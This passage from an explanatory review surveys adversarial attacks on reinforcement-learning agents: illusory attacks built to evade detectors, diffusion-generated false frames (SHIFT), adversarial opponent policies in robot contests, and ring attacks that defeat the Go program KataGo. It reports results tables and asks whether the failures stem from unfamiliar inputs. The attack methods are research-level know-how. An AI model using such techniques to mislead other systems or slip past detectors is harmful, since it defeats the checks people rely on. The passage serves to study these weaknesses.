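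Both attackers report only squares the agent has already learned, and its table gives the right move for each square. The agent fails because it makes the right move for a square it isn't on, and it fails permanently only when the attacker chooses the false reports carefully.

The order of the reports is still unusual. When the agent steps down from the square above its starting point, it should be back at the start, but the next report places it diagonally beyond the start. No ordinary game contains such a jump, so an agent with a memory could notice it. The team computed a policy with memory for the original grid and its attacker, and with eight internal states it earned almost the full reward. But they fitted it to one fixed attacker, and a new attacker might still defeat it.

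### Attacks that keep the whole sequence ordinary

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, designed attacks that avoid such jumps. They limit how much an attack $\nu$ can change the probabilities of whole sequences of observations and actions:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu\big) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of sequences in ordinary play and $\rho_\nu$ is the distribution under attack. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easily an observer could tell the two apart, and is zero when they are identical. This $\epsilon$ limits how detectable the attack is, not how much a pixel can change. If $\epsilon = 0$, no detector that sees only the agent's observations and actions can do better than guessing. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this case a perfect illusory attack.

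Their one-step example has two starting states, A and B, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. An unrestricted attacker always reports the wrong state, which cuts the agent's expected reward from 1 to 0 but makes A appear twice as often as it should. A perfect illusory attacker always reports B when the state is A, and reports A half the time when the state is B. The agent then sees A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack, but its expected reward still falls to 1/6.

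In the perfect attack on simulated control tasks, the attacker first shows the agent a mirror image of the true starting position. The attacker then simulates an ordinary episode from that position, using the actions the agent takes, and shows the agent this episode instead of the real one. In CartPole, the agent balances an imaginary pole while the real one falls. The attacker needs to know the physics of the task but nothing about the agent's network, so the attack does not rely on an input direction to which the network is highly sensitive.

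Franzmeyer and colleagues compared this attack with a second version that learns its reports by trial and error, and with the learned attack from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. They tested each attack against a detector trained on ordinary episodes, which wrongly flagged about 3 percent of ordinary episodes. The table gives average scores and, in brackets, the share of episodes the detector flagged.

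| Task | No attack | Earlier learned attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The perfect attack is the clearest counterexample to the idea that agents fail because their inputs differ from their training data. Its observations are ordinary both individually and in sequence, but it ruined the agents' performance in three tasks and lowered the Hopper agent's score by 29 percent.

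The learned version is harder to detect than the earlier attack, but it does not reproduce ordinary play exactly. On HalfCheetah, the detector flagged none of the attacked episodes. It would have flagged about 3 percent of them, the same rate as for ordinary episodes, if the two had the same distribution.

Ten people also watched short clips of Pendulum and CartPole and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. They called 34 percent of the ordinary clips different, compared with 32 percent of clips under the learned illusory attack and 81 percent under the earlier attack. The CartPole clips lasted only ten frames, and people might have noticed more in longer ones.

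### Realistic images that show the wrong scene

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) say in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that illusory attacks of this kind do not scale to images. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image in small steps. They trained the model on ordinary play to produce the next frame from the recent frames and actions. During an attack, SHIFT steers each image toward one that makes the agent choose a bad action for its true situation. It also steers the image toward one that an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary frames, can rebuild well.

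One version, SHIFT-O, continues from the true recent frames. In the AirSim driving simulator, it removed pedestrians from a crossing. The other version, SHIFT-I, continues from the false frames the agent has already seen. It made the car appear to have passed the crossing.

The table gives scores averaged over 10 runs, with an attack at every step. The DMBP defence uses its own diffusion model to reconstruct the true observation.

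| Game | DQN, no attack | DQN, SHIFT-O | DQN, SHIFT-I | DMBP, SHIFT-O | DMBP, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −14.0 | −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −354.0 | −318.0 | −184.8 | −302.0 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 9.8 | 6.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

The team tested an agent with another diffusion-based defence on Freeway, and measured realism by the autoencoder's average reconstruction error. This error was about 1.0 for both versions of SHIFT, 3.5 for PGD perturbations limited to 1/255, and 6.4 for a one-degree rotation. SHIFT-I cut the agent's score to 10.6, whereas PGD cut it only to 29.0, even with the larger limit of 15/255.

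The rotation changed slightly more of the agent's actions than SHIFT-O did (27 against 23 percent), but the agent scored higher under the rotation (27.2 against 21.8). SHIFT-O was evidently better at causing mistakes that lowered the score.

These realism figures are weaker evidence than they appear because the autoencoder that measured realism also steered the attack, and the comparison gives no reconstruction error for unaltered frames. Steering more strongly toward bad actions also raised the error, so the more harmful images were less like ordinary frames. SHIFT shows that an attack can ruin an agent's performance without visible speckle, but it does not show that the attack's images lie within the training distribution.

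### Opponents in place of altered observations

An attacker who cannot directly alter an agent's observations may still influence them by acting in the same environment. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested this in contests between two simulated robots. The victims had trained by self-play, against copies of their opponents, for at least 680 million steps. The team froze each victim and used PPO to train a new opponent against it for 20 million steps.

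In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker and cross a finish line. A normal blocker won 47 percent of games. The adversarial blocker won 86 percent, although it never stood up and just lay contorted on the ground.

The team also tested an opponent that moved at random and one that did not move, as controls standing in for random noise. Each won less than 1 percent of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo wrestling, but they won 30 to 50 percent in a penalty shootout. The shootout result is harder to interpret because the goalkeeper also wins whenever the kicker misses.

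Gleave and colleagues tested whether the adversarial blocker won through what the runner saw. They hid the blocker's actual position from the runner and showed it a fixed, typical starting position instead. The runner then did worse against the normal blocker, which won 78 percent of games, but beat the adversarial one 99 percent of the time. False but ordinary information therefore protected this runner from the adversarial blocker, although it caused the gridworld agent to fail.

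The adversary won less consistently in sumo, where a robot loses if it falls. One victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle a kneeling adversary. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62 and 45 percent of games, fewer than the best normal opponent did.

### Natural but unfamiliar

The original paper's measurements suggest that the victims failed on inputs unlike those in their training. A later summary, *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020), suggests the opposite, describing the adversarial observations as "on the manifold of naturally occurring data".

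Gleave and colleagues recorded the activity of 128 units in each victim's network. They fitted a statistical model to the activity recorded against a normal opponent, then used it to measure how probable the activity was against other opponents. Activity against the adversary was the least probable, and they call it "highly off-distribution".

The two descriptions are compatible if "natural" means physically possible. A robot can lie twisted on the floor, but a victim trained against running and blocking opponents would rarely have seen this, so these contests do not test whether an agent can fail on familiar input.

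Unfamiliar input was not enough to defeat the victims in You Shall Not Pass or sumo. The random opponent almost never won those games, though it produced activity only slightly more probable than the adversary's. In humanoid sumo, even normal opponents produced activity as improbable as the random opponent's.

This measurement also can't show whether the improbable activity causes the failure or results from it. The victims observe their own joints as well as their opponent's, so when a victim starts to fall, its network receives unusual input about its own body, which may produce some of the improbable activity. Comparing activity only up to the first bad move would help to settle this.

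### Go programs

In Go, a program doesn't receive false information, because it sees the whole board and an opponent can change the board only by making legal moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent until shortly before the capture.

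KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when its search uses 4,096 visits (steps of look-ahead) per move, but the adversary won 97 percent of 1,000 games against it at that setting. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. Human amateurs can beat the adversary, so it did not win by playing well.

Strange play alone was much less effective. Wang and colleagues tried several simple hand-written strategies, and none worked well against a version of KataGo they had patched to stop it from passing too early. One strategy won almost half its games as white against the unpatched version.

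KataGo had probably seen few such rings in self-play, so unfamiliarity could explain its mistake. A later change to its training partly tests this explanation. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions containing the ring attack, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47 percent of games against an updated KataGo at 4,096 visits, still using a ring but in a slightly different way.

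In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The first alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers then trained new attackers against each program.

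| Defended program | Search visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All five attackers used rings. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train its victim, but it won only 4 percent of games when the victim searched with 4,096 visits. The defences therefore made attacks harder without removing the weakness. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily learn to defend against all these rings, and that the differences between the rings look subtle to a human player.

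Almost every Go position is new in some respect, and KataGo handles nearly all of them well, so pointing out that each new ring was also unfamiliar in some respect is not enough to defend the off-distribution explanation. The explanation needs a measure of unfamiliarity that someone can apply before seeing whether the program fails, because otherwise any failure can count as support for it.

### How far this bears on small pixel changes

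The gridworld and the perfect illusory attacks show that an agent can fail on inputs that stay within its training distribution. Both hide the true state of the environment from the agent. Perfect image recognition would help an agent whose screen is only speckled with noise, but not one whose screen shows the ball in the wrong place.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* distinguishes a weakness in the network, which extracts the wrong features from its input, from a weakness in the policy, which would remain even with perfect features. According to the paper, the network is probably the main source of failure in Atari agents.

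Its experiments on simulated robots suggest that the two weaknesses respond to different remedies. One penalises the network for changing its action when the observation changes slightly, and the other gives the agent a memory and trains it against a learned attacker. Under the strongest attack, the Ant robot scored 2,511 with the first remedy, 716 with the second and 3,765 with both. The Hopper robot scored 1,076, 1,224 and 1,772 respectively.

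No such comparison exists for the Atari agents that Inkawhich and colleagues tested with uniform noise. If the noise was as faint as they describe, it hid nothing important, so false information is unlikely to have caused those failures. The agents may still have failed because the input was unfamiliar.
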